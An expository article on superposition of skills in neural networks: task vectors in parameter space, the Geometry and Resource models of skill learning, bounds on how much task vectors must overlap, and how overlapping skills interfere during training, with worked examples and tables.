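# Superposition of skills in neural networks with more tasks than parameter dimensions

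## Skills as directions in a network's parameters

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of weights, and they use the same weights for translation, arithmetic, spelling and everything else they can do. Superposition of skills, proposed in *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2025), is one account of how this sharing works. In this account, each skill, meaning the ability to do one kind of task, has its own direction in the space of all possible weight settings. If there are more skills than the space has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so learning one skill changes others.

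Superposition of skills is distinct from superposition of features, an older and better-known idea from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally. Superposition of features concerns the values a network computes while it processes an input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its standard form. Evidence for one kind of superposition does not necessarily support the other.

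### A network with two weights

A network with two weights can show the geometry. Suppose it multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and outputs the sum of the products. This sum is called the inner product of the weights and the input. Both weights start at 0.

Let skill A be the ability to output 1 when the input is (1, 0). At the start the network outputs 0. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and with squared error it is (1 − 0)² = 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Here it is (−2, 0), so raising the first weight lowers the loss and changing the second has no effect. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, takes a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.2, 0), the output becomes 0.2, and the loss on skill A falls to 0.64.

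This step can also affect a second skill, B, which is to output 1 for some other input. The effect depends on the inner product of B's input with A's direction, (1, 0). If B's input is (0, 1), the inner product is 0, meaning the two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles. The output stays at 0 and the loss at 1. If B's input is (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6, so the output rises to 0.12 and the loss drops to about 0.77, although nobody trained B. If B's input is (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6, so the output falls to −0.12 and the loss rises to about 1.25.

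All these input lists are vectors of length 1, so their inner products depend only on the angle between them. This inner product is called the overlap. It is positive when two directions point partly the same way and negative when they are partly opposed. The unintended change in B is called interference.

### Parameter space and activation space

A real network has the same geometry with more axes. Its weights, listed layer by layer, are the coordinates of a single point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Training moves this point through the space.

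Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give reasons for looking for a network's separate mechanisms in its parameters. Everything the network learns by gradient descent is stored there. A direction in parameter space can also span many neurons and several layers, so it can describe a computation that is spread across the network. For example, they contend that a single vector in parameter space implements a model's knowledge that the sky is blue, even if the neurons involved are scattered. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the model uses the fact, but deleting the vector should make no difference on other inputs. This is a conjecture about large models, as they tested their method only on toy networks.

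For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of values, its activations, one per neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) defines a layer's activation space as having one dimension per neuron, so a layer of width d has a d-dimensional activation space. Each new input gives a new point in activation space, while the network's point in parameter space stays fixed once training ends.

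Parameter space also has far more dimensions than activation space. Fully connecting two layers of 1,000 neurons each takes a million weights. Five thousand directions could therefore all be at right angles in the parameter space of those weights, while some would have to overlap in the activation space of either layer.

### Skills that can be counted

To compare the number of skills with the number of dimensions, one has to suppose that skills come in separate units. That picture comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, while particular abilities often appear abruptly. Their quanta hypothesis has three parts:

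- Many prediction problems break down into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, the quanta, which a model either has learned or has not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so there is a natural order in which to learn them, and larger models get further down the list.
- The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law: the k-th most useful one comes into play with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α.

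They inferred an exponent of about −1.08 from language models, which means the hundredth quantum is useful roughly 150 times less often than the first.

The hypothesis worked well on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while average performance over all tasks improved smoothly. For real text, Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient for each of 10,000 predictions that a small language model had got right. They then grouped predictions whose gradients pointed in similar directions, in effect using a direction in parameter space to identify a skill. Many of the groups, though not all, matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

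"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes the assumption that skills are discrete as probably its riskiest. On most words and word fragments, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. The hypothesis can account for this if several discrete skills, or quanta, contribute to each prediction, but the paper concedes that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. It also treats the quanta as independent, although some skills plainly build on others.

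Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, correct that last point. In their model, a network tends to acquire a quantum earlier when more examples require it and when it is easier to build from what the network already has. Among 64 small logical tasks of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones tended to come earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. They also give each missing quantum a direction in parameter space, but this direction depends on what the network has learned so far. They assume that interference is negligible, meaning that examples which do not need the quantum barely push the weights along its direction. The original model also assumed no interference, and in it every quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters.

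### The two senses of superposition

Liu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original quanta paper, keep its separate skills and their unequal frequencies but allow the skills to overlap. They replace the billions of weights with a short list of skill levels, much as the gas laws describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each atom. In their Geometry model, every skill has a task vector, which is a fixed direction in parameter space. The skill level is the inner product of that vector with the change in the weights since the start of training. The output of the two-weight network above behaved exactly this way.

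The model assumes that each skill contributes to the loss independently and that skill levels depend linearly on the weights. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption may not be fully realistic. It calls the second "not too unrealistic" because experiments have combined abilities by adding weight changes together.

The paper calls a model under-parameterised when it has more tasks than parameter dimensions, and states that in this case "skill correlation (or superposition) becomes inevitable". It describes this as one of the most intriguing phenomena in today's large language models, but gives no measurement or citation to support the remark. Other writers use "under-parameterised" for a network with too few parameters to fit its training data, which is a different condition.

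In Elhage and colleagues' account, the directions represent features, which are properties of the input such as a curve in an image or a word being plural. A layer holds features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions. The directions are then only almost orthogonal, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is tolerable if each feature is rarely active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern form of the idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that represent words or other inputs.

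| | Superposition of features | Superposition of skills |
|---|---|---|
| What has a direction | A property of the input, such as being in French | An ability, such as adding numbers |
| Where the direction lies | Activation space of a layer | Parameter space |
| Meaning | The layer represents more features than it has dimensions | Skills share parameter dimensions, and their task vectors are not at right angles |
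| Interference | Reading off one feature also picks up others active on the same input | Training one skill raises or lowers another |
| How long it lasts | For that input | Until further training moves the weights again |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) adds a condition to the definition for features. The directions must overlap, and every feature must also be recoverable to a stated accuracy. The survey's smallest example stores two yes-or-no features in a single number, the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that only the first is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 is read as neither, which is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, that happens in 1 input out of 400. The definition for skills has no accuracy condition, so skills with overlapping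 task vectors are in superposition even if the network cannot perform them all.

The survey by Shi and colleagues covers only features. It expressly excludes "parameter, model, and task-vector superposition in model merging", the practice of combining several trained models in one set of weights. Its results therefore don't directly show whether skills interfere with each other in parameter space.

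Features can overlap even when the weights behind them do not. If a layer of two neurons represents five features, their directions in the two-dimensional activation space have to overlap. But the connections into that layer consist of ten weights, two for each feature, and in the ten-dimensional parameter space each feature's pair of weights has its own axes, at right angles to the rest. When Braun and colleagues decomposed the weights of a toy network of this type, they recovered a separate component for each feature.

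*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026), a paper on model merging, gives an argument for a closer link. It derives mixing among directions in the weights from overlap among features. The derivation relies on a linear approximation of how activations relate to weights, so it shows that the two kinds of overlap can occur together, but not that they must.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) uses "parameter-space superposition" to describe networks with more parameters than their tasks need, in which solutions to several tasks coexist in the same few directions along which training moved the weights. This sense of superposition does not require more tasks than dimensions.

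### Other things called task vectors

"Task vector", like "superposition", has more than one meaning. In the Geometry model, it is the theoretical direction in parameter space along which one skill improves. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) had already used the term for something that can be computed, a model's weights after fine-tuning (extra training on one task) minus its weights before. "Fine-tuning vector" is a clearer name for this difference. Moving along it in parameter space also improves performance on the task, so it is a natural stand-in for the theoretical direction, but it includes everything that fine-tuning changed, even changes unrelated to the skill.

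Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) then applied the term "task vector" to activations in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". They replaced the final query with an unrelated word and recorded the activations at the last arrow, partway through the network. Then they inserted these activations into a run that contained a new query and no examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept around 80–90% of its usual accuracy. Without the inserted activations, it reached 10–20%.

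When the prompt contained examples of one task and the activation pattern for another was inserted, models mostly performed the inserted task. A compact activation pattern can therefore encode a task, at least when the answer is a single word or symbol. But the pattern is a point in activation space, and it does not show whether two skills compete for weights.

### Several prompted tasks at once

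The activation sense leads to another use of the word "superposition". In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt and looked at the probabilities a model gave to possible answers. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each task in random order. In one set, the tasks were to give a sum in numerals, English, French or Spanish. In another, they were to give a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters.

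In every set, each model assigned appreciable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks, a behavior Xiong and colleagues call task superposition. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 assigned the four versions of the right answer probabilities of about 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, although the prompt contained the same number of examples of each.

A model can perform several tasks at once without being trained on mixtures of tasks. A small model of about 86 million parameters was trained on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second or the sixth character of a string. When given a prompt with equal numbers of examples from two tasks, it split its probability about evenly between the two answers. Within the Qwen family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally handled more tasks at once, and their output probabilities matched the proportions of tasks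 in the prompt more closely.

Simple addition seems to be part of the mechanism. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two tasks' activation patterns into Llama-3 8B, the model again spread its probability over both tasks, but it gave more irrelevant answers than with a mixed prompt, so the average is not the whole explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result for closely related activation vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. A weighted sum of the individual examples' contributions closely reproduced the vector for the whole prompt. Their main test used prompts with one task each, so applying the result to mixtures is an inference.

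Xiong and colleagues distinguish task superposition from superposition of features because it appears in a model's output, not in its neurons. It also differs from superposition of skills. The weights don't change, so no skill improves or worsens because another was trained, and the effect can occur with only two tasks, however many parameters the model has. The effect is also brief, because the model tends to settle on a single task once it has produced the first token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer.

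## Why more skills than dimensions forces task vectors to overlap

The Geometry model of Liu and colleagues is small enough to write down in full. The weights are a point θ in a parameter space of n dimensions. Training starts at a point θ₀ and has to teach the network m tasks, each with a task vector tᵢ of length 1 and a frequency pᵢ, which is the share of the training data that belongs to it. The skill level on each task is

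sᵢ = (θ − θ₀) · tᵢ

Every skill therefore starts at 0 and rises by the distance that the weights move along its task vector. Training lowers the total loss,

ℓ = p₁L(s₁) + p₂L(s₂) + … + pₘL(sₘ)

in which the function L converts a skill level into a loss.

Liu and colleagues use two versions of L. The squared loss, (1 − s)², starts at 1, falls to 0 when the skill level s reaches 1, and rises again beyond that, so overshooting counts as an error. The cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^−s), suits classification, which includes choosing the next word in a text. With two possible answers, the network gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). A skill level of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, a level of 3 gives 95% and 0.05, and a level of −3 gives 5% and 3.05. Cross-entropy has no target level because the loss keeps falling as s increases.

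To represent unrelated skills, they draw the task vectors at random. If there are no more tasks than dimensions, they then adjust the vectors to be at right angles to one another, which they describe as a simplification. With more tasks than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be at right angles, so they keep their random directions. Task frequencies usually follow a power law, as in the quanta hypothesis.

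### Testing the two assumptions

Tasks are assumed to be independent in this model, meaning that the total loss is a weighted sum with no term that depends on two skills at once. Skills can still affect each other, because a single change in the network's weights changes many skill levels. But the assumption excludes cases where one skill is a building block for another.

Liu and colleagues found such a building block in a small two-layer network. It read strings of 32 bits and learned three parity tasks, each of which asks whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. One task used bits 1 and 2, another used bits 3 and 4, and the last used all four. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it mastered the two-bit tasks. When the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later, so the network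 had evidently been reusing its answers to the two-bit tasks.

Overlapping task vectors do not reproduce this pattern. If the vector for the four-bit task pointed partly along the other two, the skill level for that task would rise with theirs from the first step, instead of after theirs had finished rising. For this experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped task vectors and used simpler equations, in which the growth of the four-bit skill depends on the levels of the other two.

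The model also assumes that skill levels are linear in the weights, so a step along a task vector adds the same amount to the skill whatever the current weights are. This assumption fails for networks with more than one layer. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. For an input of 1, the output is the product of the two weights. Raising one weight by 0.01 then raises the output by 0.001 if both weights start at 0.1, but by 0.01 if both start at 1.

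In the parity experiment, Liu and colleagues had to raise the task's effective frequency from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 training steps to match the learning curve for the four unrelated bits. Their explanation is that the gradients for parity are small at a random starting point and grow as the network nears a solution.

The experiments cited in support of linearity add or subtract fine-tuning vectors, starting from an extensively trained network, whereas θ₀ in the Geometry model is untrained. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the linearity assumption is most plausible for small changes to a trained network and least plausible for training from scratch, which the model describes.

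Together the two assumptions make the loss convex, so training can't get stuck in a separate dip. Liu and colleagues list convexity as a limitation, since the losses of real networks are more complicated. But it also makes the model easier to analyze, because if no amount of training can teach the model a skill, the cause must lie in the directions and frequencies of the tasks.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

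A space of n dimensions contains at most n nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors. To prove this, take m such vectors and suppose that some weighted sum of them, a₁t₁ + … + aₘtₘ, equals zero. In the inner product of this sum with t₁, every term except the first vanishes, which leaves a₁ times the squared length of t₁, so a₁ must be 0. The same argument shows that every other coefficient is 0. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and an n-dimensional space contains at most n linearly independent vectors.

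With n + 1 tasks, at least two task vectors must overlap. The amount depends on the arrangement. If the first n vectors are at right angles to each other, the squares of the last vector's overlaps with them add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem, so at least one of those overlaps must be 1/√n or more in size. If the overlap is instead spread evenly, every pair overlaps by only 1/n.

The Welch bound gives a limit for any number of tasks. If m unit vectors share n dimensions and m is larger than n, then

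largest |tᵢ · tⱼ| ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

Svozil (2025) derives this bound in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*. The inner products of all pairs of vectors form an m-by-m table, the Gram matrix. Each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal consists of m ones, and the eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes, add up to m. At most n eigenvalues differ from zero, since the vectors span at most n dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at m²/n, when n eigenvalues equal m/n each. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal from this minimum and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average.

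For three tasks in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, and for 100 tasks in ten dimensions it is 0.30. As the number of tasks grows, the bound approaches 1/√n, which is 0.32 in ten dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) apply the same inequality to features in activation space and note that vectors reach the bound when they form an equiangular tight frame, an evenly spread arrangement in which all pairs overlap by the same absolute amount. Such frames can exist only if m is at most n(n + 1)/2, or 55 vectors in ten dimensions, so 100 task vectors in ten dimensions must overlap by somewhat more than the bound.

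Random vectors come close to this limit on average. If we take one unit vector as the first coordinate axis and choose another at random, their overlap is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The typical overlap is the square root of that, 1/√n, or about 0.03 in a thousand dimensions and 0.00003 in a billion. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) reports that most angles between random vectors in high dimensions are close to 90 degrees.

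### Many small overlaps add up

High-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost orthogonal directions. Suppose overlaps between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable, which allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a result by Kainen and Kůrková that an n-dimensional space holds at least e^(nε²/2) directions whose overlaps are at most ε in absolute value. For a billion dimensions and ε = 0.1, this lower bound has more than two million digits.

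The growth is slow at first. In 768 dimensions, the width of some small language models, the same formula guarantees only 46 directions, far fewer than the 768 that can be exactly orthogonal. At this tolerance, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions, guarantees more directions than exact orthogonality only in tens of thousands of dimensions. But guarantees of this type are pessimistic. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) estimates that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 directions are achievable in practice in 768 dimensions.

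These counts limit the overlap of each pair, but a skill in the Geometry model depends on its overlaps with all the others together. Suppose the weights move one unit along every task vector, so that the total change is the sum of all m vectors. Each skill then lands at its target of 1 plus interference, which is the sum of its overlaps with the m − 1 other vectors. The interference would be zero if the vectors were at right angles. For random vectors, the overlaps are as often negative as positive and partly cancel, leaving interference with a standard deviation of √((m − 1)/n).

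With 100 tasks in ten dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 3.1, against a signal of 1. More than a third of the skills would end up below zero, and the average squared loss would be about 9.9, about ten times the loss before training. With a million tasks in a billion dimensions, the standard deviation is only about 0.03, but that network has a thousand times as many dimensions as tasks. With 100 billion random tasks in the same billion dimensions, the standard deviation rises to 10, even though a typical pair of task vectors overlaps by only 0.00003.

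Svozil gives the same formula for features, but the number of interfering vectors includes only the features that are active on the current input. In the Geometry model, a single setting of the weights has to work for all m skills, including skills that are not needed for the current input, so the number of overlaps that add up is no smaller when skills are rarely needed.

### Three skills in a plane

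A better choice of weights than a plain sum can compensate for some of the interference. The amount is easy to see with three equally frequent skills and two weights.

In the first arrangement, the three task vectors point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The vectors add up to zero, so the three skill levels do too, whatever the weights are. If two skills improve, the third must get worse by their combined gain. Under squared loss, the best choice is to leave the weights where they started, which gives an average loss of 1.

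If the vectors instead point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the best compromise moves the weights along the middle direction. Least squares, the method that minimizes the sum of squared errors, gives skill levels of about 0.85, 1.21 and 0.85, and the average loss falls to 0.03. The outer skills fall a little short of their target and the middle one overshoots. Under cross-entropy, where overshooting is harmless, moving the weights further in that direction would keep improving all three skills.

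The 120-degree arrangement is the worst possible for learning, even though its largest overlap, 0.5 in absolute value, is the smallest that the Welch bound allows for three vectors in a plane. The problem is the signs of the overlaps. Reversing one vector, so that the three point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, keeps every overlap at 0.5 in absolute value but makes two of the three positive. Least squares then gives skill levels of 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67, with an average loss of 0.11. The absolute size of the overlaps is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network can learn a set of skills together.

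### When every skill can still be learned

Liu and colleagues state that in the under-parameterised case "not all skills can be learned". Whether this follows from their model depends on how the task vectors are arranged and on what counts as learning a skill. They do not derive thresholds, but their model is simple enough that we can calculate them.

Under squared loss, a skill counts as learned when its level is exactly 1. If the task vectors are linearly independent, some setting of the weights brings every skill to 1, even if the vectors overlap heavily. For example, two skills can be controlled separately even when their task vectors are only 10 degrees apart. Random task vectors are linearly independent with probability 1 as long as there are no more tasks than dimensions, so in that case overlap does not prevent any skill from reaching its target.

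Overlap can, however, force the weights to move much farther to reach the target. With 990 orthogonal task vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the weights must move a distance of √990, or about 31, to bring every skill to 1. With random task vectors, the root-mean-square distance is √(m(n − 2)/(n − m − 1)), or about 331, because the weights have to make large movements that mostly cancel. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) describes a similar difficulty in building a given data vector out of random ones, where the coefficients cannot stay bounded unless the number of random vectors is exponentially large. In a real network, such a long move would also make it less safe to assume that skill levels are linear in the weights.

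With more tasks than dimensions, random task vectors no longer allow every skill to reach 1. To find the lowest possible loss, we can treat the m skill levels as a point in m-dimensional space. Only n weights control these levels, so the points the network can reach form an n-dimensional subspace. The target is the point (1, 1, …, 1), whose squared distance from the origin is m. The loss is lowest at the point of the subspace closest to the target.

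By Pythagoras' theorem, the remaining squared error is m minus the squared length of the target's projection onto the subspace. An n-dimensional subspace captures varying shares of the m coordinate axes, but those shares always add up to n, so the average share is n/m. If each task vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, the cross-terms between axes average out to zero. The projection then keeps n/m of the target's squared length on average. For equally frequent tasks, the best expected loss is therefore

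1 − n/m

With a hundred random tasks in ten dimensions, the best parameters lower the average loss only from 1 to about 0.9. The skill levels then average 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so more than a third of them are still negative. This solution is close to the sum of the task vectors divided by ten. Dividing by ten reduces the interference from 3.1 to about 0.3, but it also reduces the signal from 1 to 0.1. If some tasks are more frequent than others, the parameters can fit those tasks more closely, and the best weighted loss is lower.

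These results hold for random vectors, but special arrangements can do much better. For example, a hundred task vectors in three dimensions can all make an angle of 60 degrees with the vertical axis, like the ribs of an open umbrella. Moving the weights two units along that axis then brings all hundred skills to exactly 1. So having more skills than dimensions forces task vectors to overlap, but does not by itself prevent any skill from being learned.

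Cross-entropy loss requires only that each skill have a positive level, because the network can then scale up the whole weight change and push the loss on every skill toward zero. The network can therefore learn all the skills together if some direction in parameter space has a positive inner product with every task vector. This means that all the task vectors lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

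James Wendel published the probability of this for random vectors in 1962. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) explains why his theorem holds. For example, given three random task vectors in a plane, the three lines through the origin perpendicular to them cut the plane into six wedges. Each skill level keeps the same sign within a wedge, so the network can produce six of the eight patterns of plus and minus. Since each vector is as likely as its opposite, the all-positive pattern has a 6 in 8 chance of being among the six. It is not among them for the vectors at 120 degrees, whose two missing patterns are all-positive and all-negative.

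The general formula requires that each vector be as likely as its opposite and that, with probability 1, any n of the vectors be linearly independent. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) shows that, under these conditions, the probability that m random vectors in n dimensions fit in one half-space equals the probability of getting at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With twice as many tasks as dimensions, there are 2n − 1 tosses, and at most n − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails, so the probability is exactly one half.

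The following values for ten dimensions come from the formulas above. They do not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper, although the team simulated 10, 20, 40 and 100 tasks in ten dimensions.

| Random tasks in ten dimensions | Lower limit on the largest overlap | Best expected squared loss, equal frequencies | Probability that all skills can be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
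| 20 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The change becomes more abrupt as the number of dimensions grows. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,900 random tasks have about a 99% probability of fitting in one half-space, while 2,100 tasks have about a 1.5% probability. Beyond the threshold, every setting of the weights leaves at least one skill no better than chance, but many others can still be better than chance. Even with 100 tasks in ten dimensions, the least-squares solution leaves more than half of the skills above chance.

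Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found the same threshold when they trained a linear classifier on random points that all carried the same label. If the points stand for task vectors, this is the Geometry model with cross-entropy loss and equal frequencies, except that the classifier has one extra constant. For large n, the points almost surely fit in a half-space if there are fewer than 2n of them and almost surely don't if there are more. Beck and colleagues also showed that the best weights for the points grow without limit as the number of points falls toward 2n from above. So near the threshold, the Geometry model again depends on long moves through parameter space, where its linearity assumption is least likely to hold.

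The thresholds of n tasks for squared loss and 2n for cross-entropy depend on the task vectors being random, but directions in trained networks may not be. Luisto measured the overlaps between input embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments before any processing, within each of 13 language models. The average overlap was positive in every model, ranging from 0.02 to 0.53. It was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 dimensions, whereas overlaps between random vectors would average 0 and typically deviate by about 0.04. Embeddings lie in activation space, so these are not measurements of task vectors. But if task vectors similarly leaned toward a common direction, far more than 2n of them could fit in one half-space.

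## How overlapping skills help and hinder one another in training

The directions of the task vectors determine which skill levels a network can reach. Overlap can also make a skill get worse for part of training, even if the network has enough dimensions to learn it fully. How far it falls depends on how frequent the other skills are and how much of them the network still has to learn.

### The effect of one training step

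Suppose a network in the Geometry model takes a small gradient step on examples of a single skill, k. The loss on k depends on the weights only through the skill level sₖ, so the step moves the weights along k's task vector. The size of the move is proportional to the slope of the loss, which for squared loss is 2(1 − sₖ), or twice the remaining error on skill k. Any other skill, i, changes by the size of the move times the overlap tᵢ · tₖ, because only the part of the move along i's own task vector affects it.

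Ordinary training mixes examples of all the skills, and each skill contributes in proportion to its frequency. Adding up the contributions gives

rate of change of sᵢ = 2 × [(tᵢ · t₁)p₁(1 − s₁) + … + (tᵢ · tₘ)pₘ(1 − sₘ)]

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. One term is skill i's own training, for which the overlap is 1. The others are interference, and each is the product of an overlap, a frequency and a remaining error.

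Two skills usually interfere with each other unequally, even though their overlap is the same in both directions. A frequent skill with a large remaining error interferes strongly with a rare one, while the rare skill hardly affects the frequent one. This interference weakens as the frequent skill's error shrinks.

The same equation holds for cross-entropy loss if 1/(1 + e^sₖ) replaces 2(1 − sₖ). When there are two possible answers, 1/(1 + e^sₖ) is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong one.

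### A rare skill that first gets worse

Suppose two skills have an overlap of −0.6, and one makes up 90% of the training data and the other 10%. Both start at 0, so each has a remaining error of 1. The frequent skill initially rises at a rate of 2 × (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1) = 1.68. The rare skill's initial rate is 2 × (0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = −0.88, so it falls, because the frequent skill's examples push it down more than five times as hard as its own examples push it up.

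The table gives the exact solution of the two equations. For comparison, the last column shows the rare skill when the two task vectors are at right angles.

| Time | Frequent skill | Rare skill | Total loss | Rare skill without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
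| 25 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The rare skill reaches its lowest point just before time 1, when the frequent skill's remaining error has shrunk to 0.24 and the two pushes on the rare skill balance. It then recovers, because two dimensions are enough for two skills whose task vectors point along different lines. The overlap only delays the rare skill, which takes about 22 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with 11.5 if the vectors are at right angles. The total loss falls throughout, so its curve doesn't show that the rare skill is getting worse early on.

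With an overlap of +0.6, the frequent skill would help the rare one instead. The rare skill would start to rise at a rate of 1.28, more than six times its rate without overlap, and reach 0.60 by time 1.

A shortage of dimensions can make the damage permanent. In the earlier example, the three task vectors lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the skill levels always add up to zero. If the skills have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their levels initially change at rates of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and training under squared loss ends with levels of 0.67, 0.33 and −1. The skill with frequency 0.3 falls at first but ends above its starting point. The rarest skill's loss rises from 1 to 4, although the total loss falls from 1 to 0.6.

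### Up to 100 skills in ten dimensions

Liu and colleagues simulated the Geometry model with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tasks in ten dimensions, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. They used SignGD, a form of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. As the number of tasks grew, the network failed to learn some skills at all and became worse than random guessing at others. Some skill levels rose and fell during training.

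They attribute the below-chance results to negative overlap with strong skills that dominate training, as in the examples above. They also report that skills did not rise and fall when there were at least as many dimensions as tasks, but in those simulations they set the task vectors at right angles, which removes all overlap. The two-skill example shows that negative overlap can produce a dip even with enough dimensions. A temporary dip therefore indicates negative overlap, not a shortage of dimensions. In this model, a skill that stays below chance after training has converged is better evidence of a shortage.

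Which skills the network learns poorly also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With 40 tasks in ten dimensions and some noise in the gradients, Liu and colleagues compared the widely used Adam with two newer optimizers, Lion and AdEMAMix. Lion learned many skills either completely or not at all. Which skills it learned was partly random, and it missed some frequent skills while learning some rarer ones. AdEMAMix was more orderly and gave more priority to frequent skills than Adam did.

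### The Resource model

Liu and colleagues also wrote down a simpler model that keeps track of skill levels without simulating any weights. In this Resource model, skills share a fixed capacity for learning, and each skill's share depends on its frequency and remaining error. The version with overlap is

rate of change of sᵢ = η × (Cᵢ₁p₁u₁ + … + Cᵢₘpₘuₘ) / (p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ + N₀)

Here uₖ is the remaining error, 1 − sₖ, and η is an effective learning rate that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The correlation matrix C contains the overlaps between task vectors, Cᵢₖ = tᵢ · tₖ. If all the task vectors are at right angles to one another, every term in the numerator is zero except the one for skill i.

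The constant N₀ represents wasted capacity, for instance from gradient noise that moves the weights back and forth. In the simulations without overlap, noisier gradients and smaller batches increased N₀, and a lower learning rate reduced it. The same value of N₀ worked for 10 and 100 tasks.

The numerator is the same sum that appears in the equation for gradient descent. The denominator is the same for every skill, so it changes the speed of learning but not the path. In the two-skill example, the rare skill still falls to −0.30 before it recovers, but the timing differs. The denominator shrinks as the errors shrink, so progress slows less than in plain gradient descent.

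This matters most for rare skills. For two skills at right angles with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, plain gradient descent takes nine times as long to bring the rare skill to 0.9 as the frequent one. In the Resource model with N₀ = 0, it takes only 1.7 times as long.

Liu and colleagues report good agreement between the Resource model and the Geometry model, including for the skills that rise and fall. However, both models are simplified, and Liu and colleagues chose N₀ to make the curves match. The agreement shows that a table of overlaps and frequencies captures most of what happens in the Geometry model, but it does not show that either model describes a language model.

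### The Domino effect

Liu and colleagues first set out to explain a pattern they named the Domino effect. They trained a small two-layer network with Adam on two parity tasks with no overlap, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the frequent one, and the rarer task took only about twice as long overall as the frequent one instead of ten times as long.

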